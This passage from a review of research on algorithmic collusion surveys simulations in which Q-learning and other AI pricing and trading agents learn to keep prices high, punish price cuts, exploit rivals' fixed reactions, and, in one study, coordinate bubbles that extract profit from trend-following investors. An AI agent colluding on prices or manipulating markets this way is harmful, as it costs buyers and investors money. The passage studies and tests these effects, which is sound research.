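Random experiments reduced this problem but did not remove it. Even programs that were still experimenting 40 per cent of the time after 10,000 periods settled at a median of 4.15 once the experiments stopped. Building in the fact that demand falls as price rises was more effective, since it lets a program correct some estimates without testing them. Competition also helped. The share of runs that ended above the competitive price was 72 per cent with three sellers and 20 per cent with four.

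Asker and colleagues then gave two sellers a one-period memory and a discount factor of 0.95. The table shows median prices, except where it gives a range.

| What the program learns from | No memory or foresight | Memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| That price, plus the fact that demand falls as price rises | 2.03 to 3.84 | 7.50 |
| Every possible price | 2.13 | 6.25 |

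In the top row, most of the increase over the competitive price occurs without foresight, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain it. In the bottom row, foresight raises the price from 2.13 to 6.25. Asker and colleagues offer an explanation for this increase that does not require the programs to have learned to punish price cuts. A program can calculate what a price cut would earn immediately, but it cannot learn what would follow a cut it never makes, so its estimate of later earnings may be left over from its random starting values.

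A small error in such an estimate is enough to prevent a price cut. At a price of 6.25, each seller earns 2.125 per period, worth 42.5 in total. Cutting to 5.84 would earn a seller 3.84 now. The program will not cut if its estimate of the value of later profits is below 40.7, about 4 per cent less than 42.5.

Programs can also miss profitable price cuts because they test the same prices at the same time. Klein describes a model by Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) in which sellers inadvertently do this while ignoring their rivals when estimating the profit from each price. In the logit market, such a seller would record a profit of 0.337 when both charged 1.93 and 0.292 when both charged 1.66, but never the 0.412 it could earn by charging 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.93. This mechanism may be fragile, since Klein reports that a similar result for sellers that choose quantities disappeared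 after minor changes to the payoffs.

### Telling the explanations apart

The forced-deviation test can distinguish between some of these explanations. It is more informative if researchers also force one seller to raise its price, because a seller trying to deter price cuts has no reason to punish a price increase.

| Why prices are high | After a forced cut | After a forced rise |
|---|---|---|
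| Sellers have learned to punish price cuts | The rival cuts too, and the cut loses money | No retaliation |
| Sellers have never properly tested a cut | The cut makes money | No retaliation |
| Sellers have learned one pair of high prices and price low otherwise | The rival cuts too, and the cut loses money | The rival cuts its price |

Calvano and colleagues' results count against the second explanation for their own market, because price cuts there lost money. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners also "retaliate" against price rises, which favours the third explanation over the first.

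Some of Calvano and colleagues' own results also fit the third explanation. When they averaged the sellers' strategies across sessions, the prices were fairly competitive almost everywhere. In one session they mapped in full, nearly any departure from the usual pair of prices led to low prices and then a climb back, even if both sellers had departed at once. The size of the punishment depended little on the size of the price cut.

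Such indiscriminate retaliation can still keep prices high, because a seller that undercut its rival would lose money whatever the rival's reason for responding. But it may work poorly in a changing market, where surprises are common. When a third seller entered and left at random, punishments were mild and many price cuts became profitable.

In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) provide indirect evidence that reactions to surprises support high prices. They penalised Q-learning sellers for pricing differently after a rival departed from its usual price, and collusion fell substantially. However, their method also steers the sellers' estimates towards competitive prices, which may explain part of the effect. Their basic definition of a defection includes price rises as well as cuts, so the result does not distinguish the first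 explanation from the third. They describe the idea that Q-learners implement punishment strategies as a modelling assumption.

### Whether firms would use such programs

*Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) questions whether these simulations describe a practical risk. The version published in *Management Science* in June 2026 concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. At the standard discount factor of 0.95 per period, profit 200 periods away is worth less than 0.004 per cent as much as the same profit today, whereas learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take about eight years.

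Calvano and colleagues acknowledged that the timescale was an open issue, but noted that prices start to rise long before learning ends. They added that firms could train their programs in simulations first, although such training may not carry over to an unfamiliar rival. Newer methods also learn faster. Sivachandran and Paleja cite work by Hettich in which deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network, reached high prices sooner than ordinary Q-learning.

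Den Boer and colleagues also object that the simulated competitors use the same algorithm, with the same settings and possible prices, and start at the same moment. They argue that this much coordination in the setup suggests an explicit cartel agreement. Rivals might run the same software because they bought it from one supplier, but they are less likely to match every setting and start together by chance.

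A firm would also have little reason to keep using Q-learning if another method earned more, and den Boer and colleagues report that the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. This is consistent with Calvano and colleagues' finding that their sellers' strategies were close to best replies, because they measured this after learning had ended and against a rival whose strategy no longer changed. They left open whether another program could exploit a Q-learner while it was still learning.

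These objections weaken the argument that firms will collude unintentionally by installing Q-learning software. They apply less clearly to other learning methods, which may need fewer periods to learn or start with more knowledge of the market.

### Electricity markets

Electricity markets suit tests of other methods because a few generators bid against each other repeatedly. Klein summarises an early simulation by Abada and Lambin (2020) in which Q-learning traders bought, stored and resold goods in a market modelled on energy trading. These traders also learned strategies that kept prices high.

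In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) use neural-network learners to set bids for four generators that supply a power grid with seven locations. Each learns how steeply to raise its generator's asking price as the generator sells more power. Its inputs are the generator's own sales and profit and the price at every location, but not rivals' bids. They trained the learners for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and whether power lines had capacity limits. The study does not treat high profits alone as evidence of collusion.

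Prices were well above cost mainly when line limits applied. Such limits can give a generator market power by preventing cheaper power from reaching some buyers, so high prices need not involve collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three suspicious cases and applied three tests:

1. They made one generator switch to its most profitable short-run bid, to see whether the others would retaliate and later return to their old bids.
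2. They retrained the generators with little memory and little weight on future profits, to see whether bids would become more competitive.
3. They let the generators take turns switching to their best short-run bids, to see whether profits would rise at first and then fall below their original level.

In the two low-demand cases, rivals retaliated in the first test and profits followed the expected pattern in the third. The medium-demand case showed neither result, although its prices were also high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute those prices to market power created by the network.

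In the second test, short-sighted generators did not bid consistently lower in any of the three cases, but in the low-demand cases they no longer retaliated when the researchers repeated the forced deviation. The researchers count this loss of retaliation as support for collusion in those cases, while accepting that market power also keeps prices high. But if bids stay high without retaliation, retaliation was probably not essential to them. The low-demand cases are therefore better evidence that generators can learn to retaliate than that retaliation caused the high prices.

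The study also cannot show how common such behaviour is, because the researchers selected the cases that looked most suspicious. The generators bid independently once trained, but the training method could use information about the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share.

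## Learned strategies against unfamiliar opponents, human and artificial

In most of the simulations described so far, programs learn together and researchers then measure the prices they charge each other. A firm that uses a trained program will usually face an opponent the program did not train with, such as a separately trained program, a person, or a rival looking for weaknesses. High prices between programs that trained together are weak evidence about the prices they would charge against these opponents.

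Suppose one seller in the logit market has learned to charge 1.93 as long as its partner does, and to price low otherwise. Its new rival has learned the same kind of strategy around a price of 1.78. Each seller's usual price now triggers the other's low price, although neither was trying to undercut. One seller may also price high while the other prices low. A seller charging 1.93 while its rival charges 1.47 earns 0.118 per period, about half what it would earn if both charged the competitive price.

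In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) paired Q-learning sellers that had trained separately and stopped them from learning further. Over 100 rounds, most sellers earned less than the competitive profit. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which rematched sellers kept learning and high prices returned after roughly 40,000 rounds, which would take more than a year for sellers that reprice every 15 minutes.

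Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, describes the problem as overfitting to the training rival and credits the point to Eschenbaum and colleagues (2022). In his own simulations of three-seller markets, 53 of the 100 best programs punished price cuts by moving through a sequence of prices together. About four-fifths of those strategies appeared only once, so a program from another training run would not have learned the same sequence.

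### Choosing a strategy without choosing the opponent

A firm that knows its program will meet strangers might choose a different program. Luo and colleagues treat that choice as a game of its own, which they call a meta-game. They first ran 500 training games in the two-seller logit market, which produced 1,000 Q-learning strategies. They scored each strategy by its profit with its training partner and by its profit against the opponent best able to exploit it. From these scores they formed three groups:

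- "less colluding" strategies, which earned little with their partners;
- "colluding" strategies, which earned a lot with their partners but were easy to exploit;
- "robust colluding" strategies, which did well on both tests.

In the meta-game, each firm picks either a group of trained programs or an untrained program, and chooses how fast its program will keep learning. The researchers then draw a program at random from each firm's group, never pairing two that trained together, and let them play for 10,000 rounds, or about three months at 15 minutes per round. They use the average profits from many such matches to find which choices are in equilibrium.

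Collusion survived when both firms had a cost of 1. In one equilibrium, both firms chose an exploitable colluding strategy that learned fast, and the collusion index reached about 0.70. In another, where firms randomised between several options, the index reached about 0.50. Training partners could exceed 0.80 with little or no further learning.

These figures leave out much of the profit lost while adapting to an unfamiliar opponent. The index in the table below covers the whole test and is calculated from the average profits that Luo and colleagues report for the equilibria in which firms randomise.

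| Market | What firms mostly chose | Collusion index over the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs 1, 10,000 rounds | Fast colluding and robust colluding strategies | Nearly 0.4 |
| Both costs 1, 3,000 rounds | Slow robust colluding strategies | About 0.2 |
| Both costs 0.8, 10,000 rounds | Slow robust colluding and less colluding strategies | About 0.2 |

A shorter test leaves less time to adapt, so firms prefer programs that are hard to exploit from the start. Lower costs make undercutting more tempting. The best cut from the monopoly price gains a seller 0.110 for one period at a cost of 0.8, compared with 0.075 at a cost of 1.

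Collusion broke down when one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8. The low-cost firm chose less collusive strategies, and the high-cost firm mostly chose robust ones to protect itself. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 0.76 with a larger cost difference, but they gave both firms the same algorithm and settings. Luo and colleagues attribute the different results to letting firms choose their strategies.

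The researchers could also rescale a program's starting estimates to match what it would earn against either a collusive or a competitive rival. With the lower estimates, firms shifted towards robust strategies and colluded less.

Two other kinds of program also had collusive equilibria. One was upper confidence bound (UCB), which picks the price with the highest average past profit plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. UCB sellers colluded more than Q-learners but were easier to exploit. An untrained Q-learner was a poor choice against trained Q-learners, but it became part of an equilibrium when firms could use it against UCB.

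The other was GPT-5 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, which played 50-round games with only four possible prices. Instead of training it, the researchers put a record of earlier play in its prompt. With no record, it charged the competitive price unless the game happened to start at high prices. Two versions earned close to monopoly profits against copies of themselves and against each other. One had a record of playing tit-for-tat, and the other a record of playing a robust Q-learner.

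The meta-game makes accidental collusion between strangers more plausible than the 100-round test does, but its conditions favour collusion. Programs train with the exact costs and demand they will later face, each firm knows its rival's cost, and rivals mostly use the same kind of algorithm. The equilibrium with an index of 0.70 also depends on which learning speeds are available. When the researchers offered a finer choice, firms no longer chose the exploitable strategies in equilibrium, and the index was around 0.40.

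### An adversary that maps its rival's reactions

Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, show how an attacker can exploit a trained seller that has stopped learning. Such a seller always responds to a given pair of prices in the same way. The attacker and the seller each have 25 possible prices, so there are 625 pairs. The attacker maps the seller's responses by varying its own price, recording each response, and steering towards the nearest pair it has not yet tried. This took at most 1,753 rounds. The attacker then searches the map for the repeating sequence of prices that earns it the most, and leads the seller into that sequence.

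The targets were three Q-learning sellers from earlier studies, each in its own market. The attacker maximised either its own profit or the two sellers' joint profit, which it split equally.

| Target seller | Profits of two trained sellers | Selfish attack: target's profit | Selfish attack: attacker's profit | Joint-profit attack: each seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart (cheapest seller wins, fixed demand) | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.300 |
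| Klein (cheapest seller wins, demand falls with price) | 0.091 and 0.091 | 0.000 | 0.243 | 0.091 |
| Calvano and colleagues (logit) | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 | 0.363 | 0.255 |

In Klein's market, where a monopolist could earn 0.25, the attacker took nearly all the profit. The logit seller lost far less, because some buyers stay with the more expensive product. It still earned slightly more than the competitive profit of 0.223, while the attacker earned more than the monopoly profit of 0.337. However, the logit seller was only mildly collusive. Its profits with its training partner correspond to an index of about 0.28, compared with 0.85 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, so the test doesn't show how much an attacker could take from a more collusive seller.

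A firm whose profit collapsed would probably retrain its program or switch it off. When Rocher and colleagues alternated between attacks and retraining, the targets recovered some profit, but both sides' profits tended to fall over time. In Tesauro and Kephart's market, both sides eventually earned nothing. An attacker might therefore prefer to raise both sellers' profits, which Rocher and colleagues call adversarial collusion. It could also limit the harm to its target. In the logit market, the attacker still earned 0.360 when the researchers required the target's profit to stay within 0.04 of its earlier level.

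In Klein's market and the logit market, the joint-profit attack produced no more profit than two trained sellers did. In Tesauro and Kephart's market, however, two trained sellers competed away almost all their profit, while the attacker raised profit to 0.300 for each seller. One sophisticated seller can therefore bring about high prices with a rival that had not learned to collude.

The attack is simpler than opponent shaping because it targets fixed reactions rather than a learning process. The rival's responses must stay the same while the attacker maps them, and the number of price combinations to map grows quickly with the number of sellers. With three sellers there are 15,625, though the attack still worked. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, combine exploitation with a direct model of how rivals behave, and argue that slightly more complex algorithms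 can overcome the objection that collusive programs are too easy to exploit.

### People and algorithms in the same laboratory market

Werner compared people with Q-learners in the same simple market. Sixty simulated buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 4. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and the cheapest seller serves everyone. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. In 2021, 313 people took part online, in three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds.

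Participants knew which sellers were algorithms, but not how the algorithms had learned. Each algorithm's profit went to a person who made no decisions, because participants might have treated an algorithm differently if nobody benefited from its profit. The algorithm had finished learning before it played against people. Werner chose it for its profits, its resistance to exploitation and its ability to recover after a price cut.

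| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered the price, but the difference was only weakly significant. Experience helped people collude. Between the first game and the third, the average price rose from 2.14 to 2.84 among pairs of people and from 1.57 to 2.40 among groups of three. By the third game, the groups of three matched the algorithms.

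The prices in algorithm-only markets come from programs that had trained together. Joint training matters less with two sellers, because the 100 best programs had all learned the same strategy and would also cooperate if paired with one another for the first time. With three sellers, only 26 of the 100 best had learned the strategy that Werner used against people.

The program's strategy is known as win-stay, lose-shift. It charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the previous round, and charges 1 in nearly every other case. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Werner reports that Kasberger and colleagues (2023) found win-stay, lose-shift to be the most common strategy among Q-learners in that game.

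Win-stay, lose-shift protects a high price better with two sellers than with three. Suppose a person charges 3 while the program charges 4, then charges 1 during the punishment, and repeats this. Against one program, the person earns 180 and then 30, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from always charging 4. Against two programs, the person earns 180 and then 20, an average of 100, which is more than the 80 from always charging 4. Other collusive programs may not have this weakness. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gave laboratory participants access to a program that charges the monopoly price against itself and that nobody can profitably exploit.

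Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found that having an algorithm as one of three sellers raised prices. Sellers could charge only a high or a low price, and they played three games of 20 to 24 rounds. The algorithm used a version of tit-for-tat. It started with the high price, then charged it with a probability equal to the share of rivals who had charged it in the previous round, such as 50 per cent if one of the two had.

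The difference between the two strategies probably explains much of the conflict with Werner's result, though the markets also differed. After a price cut, tit-for-tat returns to the high price once the two people do. Werner's program usually returns only after all three sellers have charged 1 in the same round, and both people must then raise their prices when the program does. People who don't know the rule are unlikely to do this. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) report in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* that an experiment by Schauer and Schnurr (2023) also found that coordination difficulties can push prices in mixed markets below those in all-human markets.

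Normann and Sternberg also tested whether knowing that they face software affects how much people collude. Some participants knew for certain whether their market included an algorithm, while others knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance of one. Collusion did not differ significantly between the two groups, although participants tended to associate cooperation with human rivals.

The firm with the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, which could undercut it while it still charged the high price. So a program that raises prices for everyone may be a poor purchase for the firm that installs it.

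### When a person takes over from an algorithm

Collina and colleagues ask how high prices can stay if most sellers use AI agents but one "defects" by going back to setting prices by hand. In their model, $N$ sellers with no costs offer identical products at prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller serves every buyer. The AI agents' strategies are fixed and in equilibrium, so no seller could gain by replacing its own agent. The human who takes over follows a no-regret strategy.

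These assumptions are enough to limit the price. Let $c$ be the profit the seller earned with its agent. The human cannot earn more than $c$, or the agents would not have been in equilibrium. With no regret, no single price $p$ would have earned more than $c$ either. A seller charging $p$ makes the sale whenever all its rivals charge more, so the chance of that is at most $c/p$. The average of the lowest rival price, and therefore the price buyers pay, is then at most

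$$c+\int_c^1\frac{c}{p}\,dp=c\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Total profit cannot exceed 1, so the seller with the lowest profit earns at most $1/N$. If that seller defects, the price is at most $(1+\ln N)/N$. The limit is looser for other sellers at or below the median profit, but as the market grows, it shrinks at the same rate.

If $M$ sellers defect, the limit is $M/e^{M-1}$, however many sellers there are in total.

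| Number | Price limit if the lowest-profit seller defects in a market of this many sellers | Price limit if this many sellers defect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.001 |

Collina and colleagues construct equilibria that reach these worst cases. Prices can fall much further. For example, if the AI agents punish any price cut by charging zero forever, a single defection brings the price to zero. But a defection by the highest-profit seller may change almost nothing, because in some equilibria that seller already undercuts the others slightly and they tolerate it.

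Werner's market has the same form, with prices four times as high. The limits for one defector there would be about 3.4 with two sellers and 2.8 with three. His markets with one person averaged 2.61 and 2.48, respectively. These results fit the theory but do not test it closely, because regret guarantees need many more rounds than his participants played.

The results for one defector hold under a weaker assumption than equilibrium, namely that each firm earns at least as much with its agent as it would with a no-regret strategy. The assumption that the agents' strategies are fixed matters more. If the agents know who has defected and how that person sets prices, they can settle on a new equilibrium in which the price stays close to 1, however many sellers there are. They no longer have to hold the defector's profit down, so they can let the defector charge slightly less than they do. This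 works only against a lone defector. The limit for several defectors holds whatever strategies the AI agents use, because the human defectors compete with each other.

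## Simulated financial markets: restrained trading, bubbles and runs

Sellers profit from high prices, but traders in a financial market can also buy, so a high price does not in itself help them. A trader that knows what an asset is worth profits from the gap between that value and the market price, and each order it places narrows the gap. Informed traders that collude therefore trade less, which keeps the price further from the asset's value.

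### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning traders in a market adapted from a standard model by Kyle (1985). In each period, a few speculators find out the asset's value and decide how much to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders. Another group of investors ignores information about value and buys less as the price rises. A market maker takes the other side of the remaining orders and sets the price, trying to limit its inventory costs and pricing errors. The speculators all run the same algorithm with the same settings, and the only history they use is last period's value and price.

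A simplified example shows why speculators would gain by holding back. Suppose two speculators learn that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1.

| What the speculators do | Units bought | Price rise | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 and 16 |
| Hold back | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 and 13.5 |

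When they compete, each ignores that its purchases also raise the price the other pays. Both earn more if they buy 3 units each, but either could then earn 20.25 by buying 4.5 instead. Two sellers charging the monopoly price face the same conflict.

In the example, the price reflects two-thirds of the news under competition and only half under collusion. In the full model, the market maker also adjusts how strongly the price responds to orders. Dou and colleagues report that collusion in this model made prices less informative and increased mispricing. It also reduced liquidity, meaning orders of a given size moved the price more.

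### Low noise: a price that triggers punishment

Speculators cannot see each other's orders, so they have to judge from the price whether someone has stopped colluding. Green and Porter described a suitable strategy in 1984. Each trader restrains its trading as long as the price stays near the level expected under collusion, and trades competitively if the price strays too far from it.

This works only if the price reliably shows what the others did. In the example, a speculator that deviates makes the price rise by 7.5 instead of 6. Suppose the speculators punish any rise above 7. If the noise traders' orders move the price with a standard deviation of 0.5, this rule detects 84 per cent of deviations and triggers punishment 2 per cent of the time when no one has deviated. With a standard deviation of 5, those figures are 54 and 42 per cent. Punishment then depends mostly on chance, so it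 deters very little.

Dou and colleagues prove that rational speculators cannot sustain collusion in this way when noise is high or when prices are already efficient, meaning close to the value the market maker would infer from the orders. Speculators need a price that reveals what their rivals are doing but moves little in response to their own trades, and neither kind of market provides both.

In markets with low noise and inefficient prices, the Q-learners learned price-trigger strategies. After a large price deviation, they traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits. They colluded more when noise was lower or when they gave future profits more weight, as the theory predicts.

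### High noise: giving up large trades after bad luck

The Q-learners also earned profits above the competitive level in very noisy markets, where price triggers cannot work. Dou and colleagues trace this to a learning bias they call over-pruning. If a large order coincides with unfavourable noise, the program lowers its estimate of that order's value and switches to another. The estimate may then stay too low because the program rarely tries the order again. Favourable noise has no such lasting effect because the program keeps placing the order, and later results bring the estimate back down.

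Luck matters more for large orders. If noise traders push the price up by 5, a speculator buying 3 units earns 15 less, and one buying 4 units earns 20 less. The programs are therefore more likely to give up large orders than small ones. Each program would gain by trading more, but because they all make the same mistake, they earn more than they would under competition. Asker and colleagues' sellers similarly kept prices high because they had stopped testing price cuts.

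| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Why speculators hold back | A price deviation leads to aggressive trading | Bad luck has lowered the estimates for large orders |
| Who mainly loses | Investors who ignore information about value | Noise traders |
| Effect of reducing noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
| Effect of more weight on the future | More collusion | Little change |

The last row supports the claim that two mechanisms are at work. The weight on future profits should matter if a speculator is comparing a gain now with a punishment later, but not if it has misjudged large orders. In the noisy markets, profits depended instead on how quickly the programs forgot old results. Faster forgetting made the bias worse and raised profits.

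*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) compares the programs' profits with a competitive benchmark and a perfect cartel at different levels of noise. The programs colluded when noise was low and when it was high, but not when it was moderate. This is probably because moderate noise is too strong for price triggers to work but too weak to distort what the programs learn about large orders.

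A better algorithm could disrupt the collusion that comes from learning bias. Dou and colleagues think speculators would be unlikely to adopt one, because their rivals would respond with better algorithms until hardly anyone made a profit. This argument is weak because the first firm to upgrade would gain until the others caught up, and a firm that sees only prices may not know that a rival has upgraded. Speculators would need some way to deter upgrades, just as sellers need a way to deter price cuts.

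### Planning agents that create and exploit bubbles

The traders described so far react to the results of earlier trades. In a second paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji give traders an explicit planning module, which predicts how today's trades will change later market conditions. The market also includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls. Arbitrageurs trade against mispricing but have limited means.

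When feedback trading was strong, the planning agents learned to manipulate the price in stages:

1. After good news about the asset, the speculators buy heavily at the same time and push the price above the asset's value.
2. The rise attracts feedback investors, whose purchases push the price higher.
3. The speculators sell together while the price is still high.
4. The price falls back to the asset's value.

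They can also drive the price too low and then buy. Goldstein notes that neither competitive traders nor the simpler Q-learners amplify prices this way.

A small calculation shows why the scheme needs strong feedback. Suppose an asset is worth 100, each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1, and each trade takes place at the price that results from it. Feedback investors respond to every price change the speculators cause. For each 1 the price moves, these investors buy or sell either 0.5 or 1.5 units, after subtracting the demand that arbitrageurs offset.

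| Step | Price with weak feedback (0.5) | Price with strong feedback (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Speculators buy 10 units | 110 | 110 |
| Feedback investors buy 5 or 15 units | 115 | 125 |
| Speculators sell 10 units | 105 | 115 |
| Feedback investors sell all their units | 100 | 100 |
| Speculators' total profit | −50 | +50 |

The speculators push the price up when they buy and down when they sell, so they get a worse price on both trades. They profit only if the feedback investors' purchases raise the price by more than the speculators' own purchases did. Feedback investors always lose, because they buy near the top and sell at the bottom.

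Dou and colleagues identify two obstacles to this kind of coordination. One is that each speculator is tempted to sell early once the bubble has formed. Suppose two speculators hold 5 units each when the price reaches 125. If they sell together at 115, each earns 25. If one sells first, it gets 120 and earns 50. If the feedback investors then react before the other speculator sells, the price falls to 112.5, and that speculator has to sell at 107.5 and loses 12.5.

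The other obstacle is that punishment is weak when no large bubble develops, because a trader who deviated then has little profit to lose. The planning agents overcame both obstacles without communicating, by using what Dou and colleagues call compounded price-trigger rules. Goldstein describes these rules as similar to the simpler price triggers but more complex.

The scheme also requires feedback investors who keep following trends however much they lose. Real trend-followers might change their rules or run out of money after several such episodes. New ones could replace them, but the speculators' profits would then depend on how quickly the replacements arrived.

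### How well the simulations represent real markets

Goldstein considers the simulations quite credible as evidence about real financial markets. He argues that the common worry about external validity, that people behave differently in laboratory experiments than elsewhere, hardly applies to AI agents, because "they do not know the difference between the two".

Whether these results hold in real markets depends partly on how closely the simulated market resembles a real one. Using programs instead of people does not ensure that resemblance, although Goldstein is right that a Q-learning program applies the same update rule in a simulation and on an exchange. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, changing the noise level alone makes collusion disappear and then return for a different reason. To predict what would happen in a real market, researchers would have to know how noisy it is,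 how quickly the trading programs learn, and how similar they are. Goldstein notes that data on which traders use which algorithms are not available.

Training the speculators together may also matter. Those that learned a price trigger together might do badly against traders they had not trained with, as Luo and colleagues' sellers did when rematched. But over-pruning might persist among unfamiliar traders, because it does not require them to understand each other.

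Dou and colleagues describe their work as qualitative and a proof of concept. The simulations support that description, since they show that simple programs can learn to restrain their trading without communicating. They do not show how often this happens on real exchanges, and they do not include human traders who learn alongside the programs. Goldstein reports that an initial theoretical analysis suggests people may still have an advantage in many cases.

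### Runs on a fund and the hot stove effect

Over-pruning makes speculators richer, but a similar bias can cost investors money. Anand and colleagues studied this second bias in the redemption game described earlier. In that game, 30 investors each choose between taking 1 now and staying in a fund whose payment depends on its quality $\theta$ and on how many others leave. They trained each Q-learning investor for 500,000 rounds and repeated the training 25 times.

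When the fund's return was certain, the Q-learners coordinated perfectly, all redeeming when $\theta$ was below the 0.56 threshold mentioned earlier and all staying when it was above. The researchers then introduced default risk. The fund's investments, which had always returned $2\theta$, now returned 2 with probability $\theta$ and nothing otherwise. The average return is the same, so investors who care only about averages should behave as before. The Q-learners instead redeemed at values of $\theta$ up to about 0.85, although above 0.76 an investor does better on average by staying, whatever the others do.

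Anand and colleagues explain this with the hot stove effect, a term that Denrell and March introduced in 2001. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner that avoids any action that has gone badly never finds out that the bad result was unusual.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.80 and everyone stays. Staying then pays 1.60 on average, compared with 1 for redeeming. The learning rate is 0.1, so each default reduces an investor's estimate of the payoff from staying by 10 per cent. Five defaults in a row reduce the estimate from 1.60 to 0.94, below the payoff from redeeming. The chance of this in any given five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but over hundreds of thousands of rounds it becomes likely. The investor then redeems and learns about the fund only when it experiments at random, which it does less and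 less often.

Each investor who leaves also makes staying less attractive for the rest. If the other 29 all redeem, staying at $\theta=0.80$ pays an average of 1.05, and one default is enough to push an estimate at that level below 1. This makes it hard for investors to return to the fund once most have left.

In line with this explanation, investors at $\theta=0.80$ first learned to stay and later drifted back towards redeeming. Slower learning delayed the drift, and the slowest learners had not begun to redeem by the end of the simulation. Smaller losses lowered the switching point. It fell by about 0.20, to below 0.76, when a default paid back 0.75 instead of nothing and the average return stayed the same. When all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of money, the switching point rose from about 0.85 to 0.95.

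The same learning method can produce collusion in one market and a run in another. The Q-learners in Dou and colleagues' noisy market and those in the fund both avoid an action because of past bad luck. The speculators in the noisy market avoid large orders, which raises everyone's profit because large orders hurt the other speculators. The investors in the fund avoid staying in, and since staying would help the other investors, everyone ends up worse off.

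Q-learners may also set off currency crises. In a speculative attack, traders sell a currency whose exchange rate a government is defending, and they profit if enough of them sell to overwhelm the defence. Anand and colleagues cite a two-trader simulation by Yang (2024) in which Q-learning triggered such attacks. Unlike investors who lose by joining a run on a sound fund, traders gain from coordinating in a successful attack. The simulation provides limited evidence about large markets, where coordination may be harder.

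### Language models deciding whether to run

Anand and colleagues gave the same decision to 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Each copy received the rules and the value of $\theta$, then made one choice without training in the game. The copies compared average payoffs, so default risk barely changed their choices.

When the return was certain, the copies behaved as theory predicts if redeeming or staying was clearly better. In the middle range, where both a full run and no run are equilibria, some redeemed and others stayed. Arithmetic errors did not cause this split. At $\theta=0.60$, for example, the copies correctly calculated that staying pays more than redeeming if fewer than 20 others redeem.

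The copies made different assumptions about what the others would do. Those that assumed everyone would choose the best joint outcome stayed invested. Others redeemed because they assumed everyone would play safe, treated both choices as equally likely, or prepared for the worst case. All the copies had the same prompt, and the researchers had set the model to minimise randomness, so tiny differences in computation were enough to produce different assumptions.

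The copies all reasoned the same way once each received a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. They assumed the others would redeem below some threshold, and their choices followed the global-games threshold of about 0.57. In one round with $\theta=0.55$ and errors of up to 0.05, 16 copies redeemed and 14 stayed only because their estimates differed. Q-learners came close to the theoretical result when the estimates were very accurate, but redeemed too often when errors reached 0.05.

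Anand and colleagues argue that the disagreement in the version without private estimates shows that the model was not just recalling a known solution. Their argument is less convincing for the version with private estimates, where some copies explicitly identified the set-up as a global game. The prompt gave the standard textbook description, including the distribution of the errors, which a real investor would rarely get. When the researchers removed all mention of a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming.

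### Bubbles among language-model traders

Early experiments suggested that language models would calm financial markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), by Henning and colleagues, found that models were less prone to bubbles than people. *Machine Spirits* (2026), by Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, cites a similar result by Muntoni (2025) and reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) found newer reasoning models pricing assets at their underlying value. The paper's own experiments, with 15 models, had more mixed results.

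Saxena and colleagues recreated a 2008 laboratory experiment by Hommes and colleagues. Six participants forecast an asset's price over 50 periods, and the price in each period is

$$p_t=\frac{\bar e_{t+1}+3}{1.05}$$

where $\bar e_{t+1}$ is their average forecast for the next period, 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 per cent. The asset's underlying value is 3/0.05, or 60. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and they earn more the more accurate their forecasts are. Forecasts cannot exceed 1,000.

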